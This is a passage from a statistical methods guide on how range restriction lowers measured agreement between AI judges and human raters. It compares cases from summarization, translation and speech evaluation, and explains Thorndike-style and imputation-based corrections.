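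Take a ten-point scale on which human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at 0.60 with the judge's scores. Assume that the judge is calibrated, so that outputs it scores 7 get an average human rating of 7, and likewise at every other score. With normal scores, and ignoring the ends of the scale, the figures are:

| | All outputs | Top fifth by judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.33 |
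| Regression slope | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge's mean absolute error | 1.28 points | 1.28 points |
| Error from giving every output the group's average rating | 1.60 points | 1.35 points |

The judge's typical error, which is the relevant figure for someone who needs accurate scores, is the same in both groups. The bottom row shows why the correlation still falls. The judge's error is 20% smaller than a constant guess's over all outputs, but only about 5% smaller among the top fifth. Reports of mean absolute error should therefore include the error of a constant guess on the same sample.

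Few judges are this well calibrated. Suppose instead that the judge's scores have the same mean and spread as the human ratings, again with a correlation of 0.60. Its highest scores are too high on average because they partly reflect its own errors. The mean absolute error is about 1.4 points over all outputs and 1.6 among the top fifth, which the judge overrates by 1.1 points on average. Filtering made the mean absolute error worse too, but by much less than it changed the correlation.

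Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines took another approach to the problem for models that predict how people will rate the quality of speech recordings and images. Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, define the constrained concordance index (CCI) as follows:

1. Average the human ratings of each output and compute a 95% confidence interval for the average.
2. Form all pairs of outputs and keep only those whose intervals do not overlap.
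3. Report the share of these pairs that the model puts in the same order as the human averages.

A CCI of 0.90 means the model correctly orders nine in ten of the pairs on which the human ratings clearly differ. Narrow samples contain many pairs that humans can barely tell apart, and a model orders those little better than chance. CCI leaves these pairs out, which removes much of the effect of a narrow range.

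In an invented example, a judge correctly orders 95% of pairs with a large quality gap, 80% with a moderate gap and 55% with almost none. These groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of pairs in a wide sample, and 10%, 30% and 60% in a narrow one. Pairwise accuracy across all pairs is 82.5% in the wide sample and 66.5% in the narrow one. When the near-ties are excluded, it falls only from 89% to 84%. It still falls because large gaps make up a smaller share of the remaining pairs in the narrow sample.

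Ragano and colleagues tested the CCI with two speech-quality models on three datasets. They split each dataset by human rating, once at the median and once into quarters, and compared each statistic in the lowest and highest groups with its value on the full dataset. The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations differed much more from their full-dataset values than the CCI did. A test with an image-quality model gave similar results.

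Using the index to validate an AI judge requires several ratings per output, but most judge studies have few. The interval around a speech recording's average rating may span 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale with 24 raters, but it can exceed 1.5 points with six. Few pairs from a narrow sample would then qualify. The published formula also has no rule for pairs that the judge scores equally. Language-model judges often produce such ties, so a team would have to decide in advance whether a tie counts as half right or wrong.

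CCI values are also much higher than ordinary pairwise accuracy, because the index itself filters out unclear cases. One of the speech models had a CCI of 0.96 on a dataset where its Kendall correlation was 0.73, which means it ordered about 86% of all pairs correctly. For a judge that only has to separate clearly good outputs from clearly bad ones, 0.96 may be the relevant figure. In best-of-n selection, where the leading candidates are often close in quality, the index leaves out many of the comparisons that decide the result.

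## Compare the prediction with measured cases

The range-restriction formulas predict low correlations in any narrow band of quality, whether the outputs are poor, average or excellent. If a judge has real trouble with good outputs, its correlations should be lower only in the top band. A validation sample of only good outputs cannot distinguish these two explanations. Researchers who study automatic summaries argued over both before language models were commonly used as judges.

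### The dispute over summaries

An automatic metric scores a machine-written summary or translation, usually by comparing it with one that a person wrote. Researchers chose among metrics using human ratings from old competitions. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) pointed out that newer systems were typically better than the best entrants in those competitions. Metrics that behaved similarly on average-scoring summaries disagreed strongly on high-scoring ones, and Peyrard called for human ratings of high-scoring summaries to show which metrics to trust.

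Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, showed that this comparison had changed two things at once. It set the full range of summaries against the top part alone, so the second group was both better and less varied. They used six metrics and several hundred machine-generated summaries of each document. For each summary they averaged the six scores, then cut each document's range of averages into three equal parts and computed Kendall's τ between metrics in each part. These are some of the results on TAC, a collection from competitions in 2008 and 2009:

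| Pair of metrics | Full range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third | Predicted for a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and MoverScore | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-2 and JS divergence | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Agreement between the metrics fell in every third of the quality range, so the width of the range mattered more than whether the summaries in it were good or bad. Of the 15 pairs of metrics, 13 agreed least in the bottom third. On a second collection, of news articles, eight pairs agreed least in the top third and six in the bottom third.

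The last column applies the formula for indirect selection, with the average of the six metrics as the filter score Z. It makes the rough assumptions that all six vary equally, that scores spread evenly over the range (so u is one third), and that τ converts to a correlation as it does for normal scores. The formula still explains why ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L lost little of their agreement with each other, while BERTScore and ROUGE-1 lost most of theirs. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both count words shared with the reference summary, so they have much in common beyond what the average captures. Filtering on an average that includes both metrics being compared also lowers their agreement further, through Berkson's paradox.

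Another of Peyrard's measures was misleading by construction. For a given summary, it took the summaries that at least one metric ranked above it and calculated the share that every metric ranked above it. This share shrank as the given summary improved. Bhandari and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers and got the same decline.

Both papers compare metrics with each other, not with human ratings. Two metrics can agree because they make the same mistakes, and when they disagree, the comparison does not show which is wrong. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes work by Goyal and colleagues in which GPT-3's summaries scored much lower on automatic metrics than those of older, specially trained systems, although people preferred GPT-3's. This is separate evidence of a real failure on good summaries, because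 a narrow range makes rankings noisier but does not lower one system's average score.

### Machine translation

The same problem appears in machine translation, where human ratings are available. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people rate competing translation systems, then checks which automatic metrics rank the systems similarly. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that in 2019 the organizers found correlations with human ratings as high as 0.9 for the leading metrics over all systems. As the organizers dropped the worst systems until only the best four remained, the correlation fell towards zero or below for seven of 18 language pairs.

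The pattern did not follow translation quality, as it would if metrics had trouble with good translations. In four language pairs, the best systems were close to human translators. As the group shrank, correlations fell for two of these pairs, stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. They also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality. Mathur and colleagues also cite a study of single sentences in which metrics were better at telling good translations apart than at telling poor ones apart.

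A correlation over four systems is also very unstable. To compare groups of equal size, Mathur and colleagues sorted the systems by human rating and moved a window of four or eight up the list, one system at a time. For German–English, the metric BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a human translation, correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth. For the top four, the correlation was −1, although only one system had changed. Larger windows gave steadier results and showed no consistent trend from poor systems to good ones. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the typical 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as quality rises.

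Unusually bad systems had a large effect in the other direction. The researchers flagged outliers by their distance from the median human rating and recomputed each correlation without them.

| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
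| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

This is range widening, and the English–German figures allow a check on the formula. The outliers stand out on human ratings, so they widen the spread of those ratings by the same factor for every metric. BLEU's rise from 0.81 to 0.97 implies a factor of about 2.9. For the four other metrics that use a human translation as reference, that factor predicts correlations of 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99 with the outliers included. The measured values were 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because correlations this close to 1 leave little room for error. In English–Kazakh, where only nine systems remained, the same five metrics imply different factors, ranging from 1.9 to 4.2.

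For YiSi-2, which compares a translation directly with the original text, the formula predicts a correlation near zero with the outliers included, but the measured value was 0.92. YiSi-2 gave the worst system a low score but could not rank the rest, so its relation to human ratings was far from linear. A team that saw only the 0.92 would have badly overrated it.

Removing outliers can also hide a metric's errors. Most metrics scored the Gujarati–English outlier too high, and dropping it removed the evidence. Some researchers instead add weak systems on purpose. Dai and colleagues mention a summarization benchmark whose builders included models trained for only 250 steps, to make sure that quality varied.

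WMT has since dropped Pearson correlation. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, use soft pairwise accuracy to compare whole systems. For each pair of systems, they calculate the p-value for the first being better, once from the human ratings (pₕ) and once from the metric (pₘ), and score the pair as 1 − |pₕ − pₘ|. When the human ratings show no clear difference between two systems, a metric gets full credit if its p-value matches the human one and loses credit if its p-value is close to 0 or 1. For individual passages, they compare translations of the same passage and treat small differences in metric scores as ties. In 14 of 16 language pairs, they also collected two human ratings per translation, so that one person's ratings can serve as a benchmark for the metrics.

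These statistics handle close comparisons better, but the sample is still filtered. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the budget did not cover human ratings for every system, so the organizers used an automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair, starting with the eight best small, open systems. For most languages, the ranking combined scores from two language-model judges and three metrics trained on human ratings.

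For English–Egyptian Arabic, the filtering kept 18 of 37 systems. GPT-4.1, one of the judges, gave the systems average scores with a standard deviation of 14.3 across all 37 and 7.6 across the 18 kept, a restriction ratio of 0.53. If the filtering had used only GPT-4.1's scores, a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings would have fallen to about 0.74.

A second filter has the opposite effect. To bring out differences between systems, people rated only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. Because the 2025 results come from strong systems on inputs they translated differently, agreement on ordinary translations could be higher or lower.

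The filters may also have affected which metrics did well. On individual passages, simple reference-based metrics outranked trained metrics that had led in recent years. Selection by trained metrics could have contributed to this result, because a filter lowers measured agreement with human raters most for the metrics that resemble it. The effect is probably mild, since the filter removed whole systems rather than single passages. Kocmi and colleagues also note that some systems had been optimized for the metrics in the ranking. Lavie and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

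### Speech quality

Ragano and colleagues tested the constrained concordance index on three sets of human-rated speech recordings, each containing between 176 and 384 files. Over the full sets, the speech-quality model PESQ correlated with average human ratings at 0.84, 0.81 and 0.90, and a second model, ViSQOL, at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.82.

The paper plots how far these correlations moved in the worst and best halves and quarters but does not list the values. For PESQ, the formula predicts correlations of 0.68, 0.64 and 0.78 in either half of the range, and 0.61, 0.56 and 0.71 in the top or bottom quarter. A narrow range would produce lower correlations at both ends, but lower correlations do not rule out some extra weakness at either end.

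### Language-model judges

Few researchers have directly tested how filtering affects agreement between language-model judges and human raters. A direct test would collect human ratings of unfiltered outputs and measure agreement before and after applying a known filter. Landesberg's comparison of agreement across and within prompts comes close, but most other studies report agreement by band or compare judges with one another.

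*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the study of business advice, attributes one weak result to a narrow range. The published figures only partly support that explanation.

| Quality of the advice | Rank correlation | Judge's average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Keeping to constraints | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
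| Expert would agree with it | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

The experts' ratings for keeping to constraints were even closer to the maximum of 5 than their ratings for actionability, yet the judge's scores for constraints had a correlation of 0.898 with theirs. Only the judge's average is unusually high for actionability. For a narrower range of scores alone to explain the drop from 0.898 to 0.530 for actionability, the judge's actionability scores would have to vary only about 0.3 times as much as its constraint scores, which can't be determined from averages.

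Chance could also explain why the correlation was weakest on actionability, at 0.530, because *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* used only ten scenarios. An approximate 95% interval around that correlation runs from −0.15 to 0.87. Actionability was also the criterion on which the judge's average score was closest to the experts'.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored emotional-support conversations on a ten-point scale. They agreed most where the main judge's scores were highest, so agreement did not simply decline at the top of the scale. The standard deviation among the judges was 1.15 where the main judge gave 8 or more, 1.55 where it gave 4 to 7, and 2.32 where it gave less than 4. However, only 62 of the 2,673 scores fell in the bottom band, and the figures compare judges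 with each other, so they are not direct evidence about agreement with human raters.

The same paper also describes disagreement as greatest for middling scores. Different ways of forming the bands could produce both patterns. If one judge's score sets the band, a low score from that judge puts a conversation in the bottom band even when the other four judges scored it highly, which inflates disagreement there. If the average of all five scores sets the band, a conversation lands in the top or bottom band only when the judges agree, so disagreement tends to peak in the middle.

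Huang and colleagues give a clearer example of a ceiling effect. They attribute the low reliability of their safety dimension to scores bunched near the maximum, not to disagreement among judges.

Research on search engines has measured how well an AI judge agrees with people about the top of a ranking. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) ranked the search systems from each of five years of a competition, once by human judgments of which documents were relevant and once by GPT-4's. Two scoring methods for each year gave ten comparisons. Kendall's τ between the rankings ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. A version of τ that gives more weight to errors near the top was lower in all ten, by 0.01 to 0.15. Rank-biased overlap, which they set to concentrate on the first three or four systems, ranged from 0.11 to 0.97 and was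 higher than τ in two comparisons.

Otero and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments are unfair to top systems. A narrow range could explain part of the drop, because none of these statistics adjusts for how close the leading systems are. People and GPT-4 judged different queries, which also adds disagreement.

Another of their results is harder to attribute to range. Among pairs of systems with no statistically significant difference in human judgments, 36% to 72% differed significantly in GPT-4's judgments, even with equal numbers of queries. Random noise would rarely produce so many significant differences. Some may be real differences that the human judgments were too few to detect, but a consistent bias in GPT-4's judgments is also likely.

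*PriorProof* (2026), a smaller study, found higher agreement when the gap between outputs was large. It introduces an automatic score for how novel a mathematical proof's techniques are, and compares the score with the majority judgment of three human raters on 76 pairs of proofs. Agreement was 63% for the quarter of pairs with the smallest score gaps, then 58%, 74% and 84% for the quarters with increasingly large gaps. Each quarter has only 19 pairs, so the confidence intervals are wide and only the contrast between small and large gaps is informative.

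*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured the noise in judges' scores by having them score the same answers 50 times. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, while the average scores of competing answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36. If the noise is normal and independent, a judge that scores each answer once will rank the answer with the higher average first only 59% to 66% of the time. The same noise would almost never reverse the order of two answers three points apart.

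A wide range does not guarantee agreement either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the researchers deliberately widened the range of the sample, but judges and humans still correlated at only 0.14 for deference on individual outputs, compared with 0.60 for guardedness.

### Telling a narrow range from a weaker judge

A team with human ratings of unfiltered outputs can separate the two explanations in three steps.

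1. Sort the outputs by the judge's score into bands of equal width, and compute the correlation and the standard deviation of the scores in each. Similarly low correlations in every band point to a narrow range. A low correlation only at the top calls for the next two steps.
2. Fit one line that predicts a single person's ratings from the judge's scores over all outputs. In each band, compute the average distance of the ratings from that line, counting ratings below it as negative, and the variance around it. If range is the only problem, the average is close to zero and the variance is the same in every band. Also fit a separate line within the top band, because a flatter slope means that the judge is less sensitive to quality there.
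3. Have a second person rate the same outputs independently. Half the variance of the differences between the two people's ratings estimates one person's rating error. Subtract it from the variance in step 2. The remainder is the part of quality that the judge misses.

The bands need equal width because bands with equal numbers of outputs can differ greatly in spread. Ragano and colleagues simulated 1,000 data points with a correlation of 0.80 and split them into three groups with the same number in each. The middle group covered 0.55 points of the scale, and the outer groups covered about 1.6 points each. For normal scores and the same judge with the same errors, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.31 in the middle group and 0.58 in the outer ones. Even equal-width bands can differ in spread if outputs cluster at one edge, which is why step 1 includes the standard deviation.

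Sorting by human rating would distort the second step. The outputs a person rated highest include some they overrated, so the judge would seem too harsh on them even if it wasn't.

Suppose human ratings have a variance of 4, two people's ratings correlate at 0.80, and human ratings correlate with the judge's scores at 0.60. Over all outputs, the variance around the line is then 2.56, of which 0.80 is human rating error and 1.76 is the judge's error. The table shows three possible results for the 20% of outputs that the judge scored highest.

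| What is happening | Correlation | Variance around the line | Human rating error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range only | 0.33 | 2.56 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| People agree less on good outputs | 0.28 | 3.56 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Judge is worse on good outputs | 0.28 | 3.56 | 0.80 | 2.76 |

The last two rows have the same correlation, and only the second human rating distinguishes them. In all three rows, most of the drop in correlation from 0.60 comes from the narrow range.

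A team would need roughly 300 rated outputs in each band for the test to detect a rise in variance from 2.56 to 3.56 four times out of five. The ten scenarios in the managerial study and the 19 pairs per group in *PriorProof* are far too few.

Agreement between judges and humans also has to be measured the same way as agreement among humans. An average of several people's ratings contains less error than one person's, so a judge correlates better with the average than with any individual. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges correlated with individual humans at 0.418 on one measure of answer quality, and the humans correlated with each other at 0.474. Correlating the judges with the average of the three humans' ratings instead made the judges look better than the humans.

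The managerial study has the same mismatch. It compares the judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts (0.715) with the correlation between pairs of experts (0.158). If the experts are interchangeable, one of them would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is about twice that figure, whereas it is about four and a half times the correlation between pairs.

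Human disagreement can also concentrate in part of a sample. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded essays from the Thai bar examination. On the contested cases, one examiner gave marks between 1 and 2, while the other two gave marks between 6 and 8. On the 12 uncontested cases, each of the 29 human and AI raters averaged between 5.5 and 6.3. Two AI judges correlated highly with the strict examiner overall, but on the contested cases they averaged 4.67 and 4.50, between the two sides. Their high correlation came from the uncontested cases. No judge could have matched all three examiners on the contested cases, so a low correlation there would be weak evidence against a judge.

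Without new human ratings, a team can compare several judges on the same good outputs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) did this for high-quality translations. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave far more ties than GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.5-Flash. It also changed its preference more often when the researchers reversed the order of the two translations. On their measure of such reversals, it scored 51.4 for Chinese, against 12.6 for Gemini-3.5-Flash. All the judges faced the same narrow range of quality, so the extra ties and reversals suggest a weaker judge. Few ties and no reversals would not show that a judge is accurate, because it could still consistently prefer the worse translation.

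## Correct a correlation with the range-restriction formulas

A team whose human ratings cover only filtered outputs can still estimate the judge's correlation with human raters over all outputs. It solves the prediction formulas for ρ given r, using properties of the raw outputs that can be measured without human ratings.

1. Find the selection variable, meaning the score that decided which outputs could reach the raters. It may be the judge's score, another model's score or several scores.
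2. Run the filter and the judge on a random batch of raw outputs. Divide the selection variable's standard deviation in the rated sample by its standard deviation in the raw batch to get u.
3. Choose the correction that fits the selection variable.
4. Compute ρ.
5. Attach a confidence interval, which will usually be wider than the one around r.

| What the filter selected on | Correction | What it needs besides r |
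|---|---|---|
| The judge's score, X | Case 2 | u for X |
| Another recorded score, Z | Case 3 | u for Z, and Z's correlations with X and Y among survivors |
| Several recorded scores | Pearson–Lawley | Variances and covariances of those scores among raw outputs |
| A score that nobody recorded | Case 4 | u for X, the judge's reliability, and an assumption that the team cannot check |

The names Case 2 and Case 3 come from Thorndike's 1949 book. All four corrections assume straight-line relations and even scatter, as the forward formulas do.

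### When the filter used the judge's score

Case 2 reverses the formula for direct selection:

ρ = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

For the judge whose correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.33 when a filter kept the fifth of outputs it scored highest, u was 0.47. Then r/u is 0.70, the denominator is √(1 − 0.11 + 0.49) = 1.18, and ρ is 0.60, as it was before filtering. The formula also corrects for range widening. If a team discarded the middling scores, so that u is 1.25, it lowers a correlation of 0.68 to about 0.60. On the college admission scores in *Direct Selection*, where r was 0.43 and u was 0.51, Case 2 gives 0.68, compared with 0.66 in the full group.

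The correction stretches the sampling error along with the correlation. With 200 rated outputs and an r of 0.33, the standard error of r is about (1 − r²)/√n = 0.063. If u is known accurately, correcting r multiplies its standard error by

(1/u) / (1 − r² + r²/u²)^(3/2)

which is 1.3 here, so the standard error of the corrected figure is 0.082. For an interval, it is simplest to compute the usual one for r and put both ends through the formula. The 95% interval for r runs from 0.20 to 0.45, and the corrected interval runs from 0.40 to 0.73. A judge at the bottom of that interval is much less useful than one at the top.

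Comparing this with a random sample of raw outputs shows how much information the filter removed. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.60 and 200 rated outputs that passed the filter.

| Outputs kept | Standard error of r | Standard error after correction | Random raw outputs that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 80% | 0.053 | 0.055 | 137 |
| Top half | 0.059 | 0.066 | 94 |
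| Top fifth | 0.063 | 0.082 | 61 |
| Top tenth | 0.065 | 0.092 | 48 |

A team that can still get unfiltered outputs rated would therefore do better to rate 100 of them than to correct the correlation from 200 outputs that passed a filter keeping the top fifth. Correction loses more precision when the judge is weak. If the true correlation is 0.30, correcting for the same filter nearly doubles the standard error, from 0.069 to 0.133.

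These figures don't include error in u. When r is 0.33, the corrected correlation is 0.66 if u is 0.40 but 0.54 if u is 0.55. Calculating u takes only machine scores, so scoring several thousand raw outputs makes this error small. The team can account for the remaining error by bootstrapping, which means redrawing both samples at random, with replacement, many times and repeating the whole calculation each time.

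### When the filter used another recorded score

Case 3 needs three correlations from the filtered sample: r between judge and humans, rxz between judge and filter, and ryz between humans and filter. Write m = 1/u² − 1, where u is now the restriction ratio of the filter's score Z. Then

ρ = (r + m·rxz·ryz) / √((1 + m·rxz²)(1 + m·ryz²))

In the earlier example of indirect selection, the judge's correlation with humans was 0.60 over all outputs and 0.46 after a filter on Z kept the top fifth. Among the outputs that were kept, rxz is 0.42 and ryz is 0.26. Since u is 0.47, m is about 3.5. The numerator is then 0.85 and the denominator is 1.42, so Case 3 gives 0.60, which matches the correlation over all outputs.

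Case 2 gives the wrong answer here, and its estimate can be too low or too high depending on the u used. The standard deviation of the judge's scores among survivors is 0.79 times its value before filtering, and Case 2 with that ratio returns 0.55, an underestimate. Someone who knows only that a fifth of outputs passed might instead use the u for a top-fifth cut, 0.47, and get 0.75. This is too high because that u is correct only if the filter selected purely on the judge's score. Zimmermann and colleagues' simulated applicants, admitted on the sum of a test score and school grades, show the underestimate. The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 to 0.37, and Case 2 with the narrowed spread of test scores would raise it only to about 0.45.

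### Several filters at once

The Pearson–Lawley correction extends Case 3 to any number of recorded scores. Among the survivors, regress the judge's scores and the human ratings on all the filter scores together. This gives two lists of coefficients, bₓ and b_y, and the covariance e of the two sets of residuals. A filter that uses only those scores leaves the coefficients and the residuals alone. It changes only the variances and covariances of the filter scores, so the team takes those from the raw batch, as a matrix Σ, and computes

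covariance of X and Y before filtering = e + bₓᵀ Σ b_y

The same formula with the matching residual variance and coefficients gives each score's variance before filtering. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives ρ.

Σ is often hard to obtain in human hiring because candidates who fail the first test never take the second, so nobody knows how the whole pool would have scored on it. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, note that the traditional corrections do not directly apply when candidates must pass several selection stages in sequence, and they cite work by Mendoza and colleagues as an exception. A team with an AI pipeline can usually avoid missing scores by running every filter on the whole raw batch, including outputs that an earlier filter would reject.

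Treating the judge's own score as one of the recorded scores, even if no filter used it, reduces sampling error without requiring more human ratings. In the example with Z, a regression of human ratings on both scores gives 0.49 × X + 0.16 × Z in standardized units. Since X and Z correlate at 0.7 over raw outputs, the covariance of judge and humans is 0.49 + 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.60. Case 3 gives the same number but has more sampling error because it ignores the judge's scores on rejected outputs.

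### Treating rejected outputs as missing ratings

Statisticians can also treat the uncollected ratings as missing data. This works only if, given the recorded scores, the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on the rating itself. The condition holds when the filter uses X or a recorded Z, but fails when an editor restores rejected answers based on personal judgement.

One method, maximum likelihood, finds the means, variances and correlations that make all the observed scores most probable, including the judge's scores for outputs that have no human rating. If the scores are normal, and the judge and filter have scored every output, it amounts to the regression calculation above. The other, multiple imputation, fills in the missing ratings:

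1. Fit a model that predicts human ratings from the recorded scores among the rated outputs.
2. Draw a plausible rating for every unrated output, with random scatter around the prediction and allowance for uncertainty in the model.
3. Compute the correlation over the completed set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 20 times, and average the results.

The scatter in step 2 is essential because filling in the predicted rating alone would put every imputed output exactly on the line and overstate the judge's agreement with human raters.

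Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range*, compared both methods with Thorndike's formulas. They simulated 5,000 normal datasets of 500 cases for each kind of selection, with correlations from 0.10 to 0.90, and kept the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The table shows the standard deviation of the errors in the corrected correlation.

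| Cases kept | Direct selection, Case 2 | Indirect selection, Case 3 | Indirect selection, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.237 | 0.168 | 0.131 |
| 20% | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| 30% | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.037 |

Average errors were close to zero except when very few cases survived. Under direct selection the three methods were equally accurate, which makes sense because they use the same information. Under indirect selection, maximum likelihood and multiple imputation were clearly more precise than Case 3. The gain at 20% is about what Case 3 would get from 1.7 times as many ratings. (Anyone copying Case 3 from this paper should know that the printed formula has the spread of X in the denominator, where the spread of Z belongs. With the misprint, the example above would come out at 0.79.)

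Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel advise against correcting when fewer than 30% of cases survive, which would rule out the top-fifth filter in the examples here. That limit partly reflects their sample size. Thirty per cent of 500 is 150 rated cases, and a pipeline that passes 10% of 50,000 outputs could supply many more. But a strict filter is still a reason for caution, because more ratings do not make it any safer to extend a line far below the cut.

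Human labels are often pass or fail, and Pfaffel and colleagues tested that case separately, again with 5,000 datasets of 500 cases in each condition. The share of good cases before selection ranged from 10% to 90%. They simulated labels made by splitting a continuous opinion in two, as when a rater passes any answer that seems good enough, and labels for two naturally distinct groups, such as programs that run and programs that crash. For both kinds, the imputation model was a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that each unrated case is good.

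Thorndike's formulas underestimated the correlation by up to 0.06 on average. Multiple imputation was nearly unbiased when at least 30% of cases remained after filtering. When only 10% remained, it did worse than the formulas, underestimating the correlation by 0.07 to 0.12. For labels that marked naturally distinct groups, the formulas' mean squared error was 2 to 12 times that of imputation. For labels made by dividing a continuous opinion into categories, imputation's advantage was smaller, and under direct selection it disappeared when 30% or 40% of cases remained. Imputation's relative advantage was largest when nearly all cases remained, but both methods were accurate then.

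Unlike the formulas, imputation also estimates the base rate. Its typical error was about 4 to 5 percentage points when half of the cases passed selection, and 8 to 9 points when 30% did. When only 10% passed, it overestimated the base rate by 7 to 8 points on average. Pfaffel and colleagues recommend that organizations keep the test scores of rejected applicants, because all of these corrections depend on them. An AI team should likewise log the scores of the outputs its filters reject.

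### When nobody recorded the filter's score

Case 4 applies when nobody recorded the selection variable. Hunter, Schmidt and Le published it in 2006, and *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006) tested it. Le and Schmidt argue that Case 3 can rarely be applied because hiring usually depends on things like recommendation letters and unquantified impressions.

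The method separates a score into a stable part and random error. An unrecorded filter cannot select on the judge's random error, so it narrows the stable part by more than it narrows the observed scores. The correction has to use that larger narrowing. Let R be the judge's reliability over raw outputs, which a team can estimate as the correlation between two independent runs of the judge. The steps are:

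1. Find the restriction ratio of the stable part: u_T = √((u² − 1 + R) / R).
2. Find the judge's reliability among survivors: R′ = 1 − (1 − R)/u².
3. Divide r by √R′, and apply Case 2 to the result with u_T in place of u.
4. Multiply by √R to return to the judge's actual, noisy scores.

Le and Schmidt also correct for error in the outcome measure, so their result estimates the correlation with perfectly reliable ratings. If the judge always gives the same output the same score, R is 1 and Case 4 is identical to Case 2.

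The key assumption is that the filter is related to human ratings only through whatever the judge stably measures. The filtered data cannot confirm this assumption, which would fail if the filter checked facts and the judge scored only style. The next table applies the corrections to four filters that each keep the top fifth on Z, with R set to 0.80. Case 3, which uses the recorded Z, returns the true value in every row.

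| True ρ | Filter's correlation with judge, with humans | r after filtering | Case 2, u from the pass rate | Case 2, judge's own u | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.40 | 0.8, 0.7 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0, 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Case 4 does well in the top row because its assumption nearly holds there. The assumption implies a correlation of 0.525 between the filter and the human ratings, and the actual correlation is 0.5. In the other rows, Case 4 does no better than leaving r uncorrected, and in two of them it does worse. Neither Case 2 nor Case 4 can restore a correlation whose sign has flipped, because both only increase its magnitude.

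Le and Schmidt tested violations of the assumption in 648 combinations of conditions, calculated without sampling error, and Case 4 was still more accurate than Case 2. But they only tested violations that made the filter's correlation with the outcome stronger than the assumption implies, by up to half. Both methods tend to correct too little under those violations, which favours Case 4 because it gives larger estimates. In the second row of the table, the correlation is weaker than the assumption implies, and Case 4 overshoots by more than Case 2.

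### The dispute over correcting too little or too much

Personnel psychologists have argued for two decades over whether their range-restriction corrections are too small or too large. Both sides accept the formulas but disagree about which numbers to put into them. A team validating an AI judge can choose the wrong numbers in the same ways.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that earlier meta-analyses had corrected too little because they applied Case 2, the formula for direct selection, to selection that was indirect. When a test contains random error, u_T is smaller than u, so Case 4 always gives a larger corrected correlation than Case 2. Le and Schmidt used the new method to reanalyse a meta-analysis of job interviews that had used the direct formula, and its substantive conclusions changed.

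In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue, to the contrary, that many meta-analysts used a u that was far too small. Most validation studies test existing employees, whom the company hired on some other basis, so the spread of scores on the new test should have narrowed only slightly. Because the applicant pool is unknown in such studies, researchers borrowed u from the minority of studies that had tested applicants. One European meta-analysis of ability tests included 120 studies, about 78% of which had tested existing employees, but took its average ratio, equivalent to a u of 0.62, from 20 of them. Correcting for range restriction and for errors in performance ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

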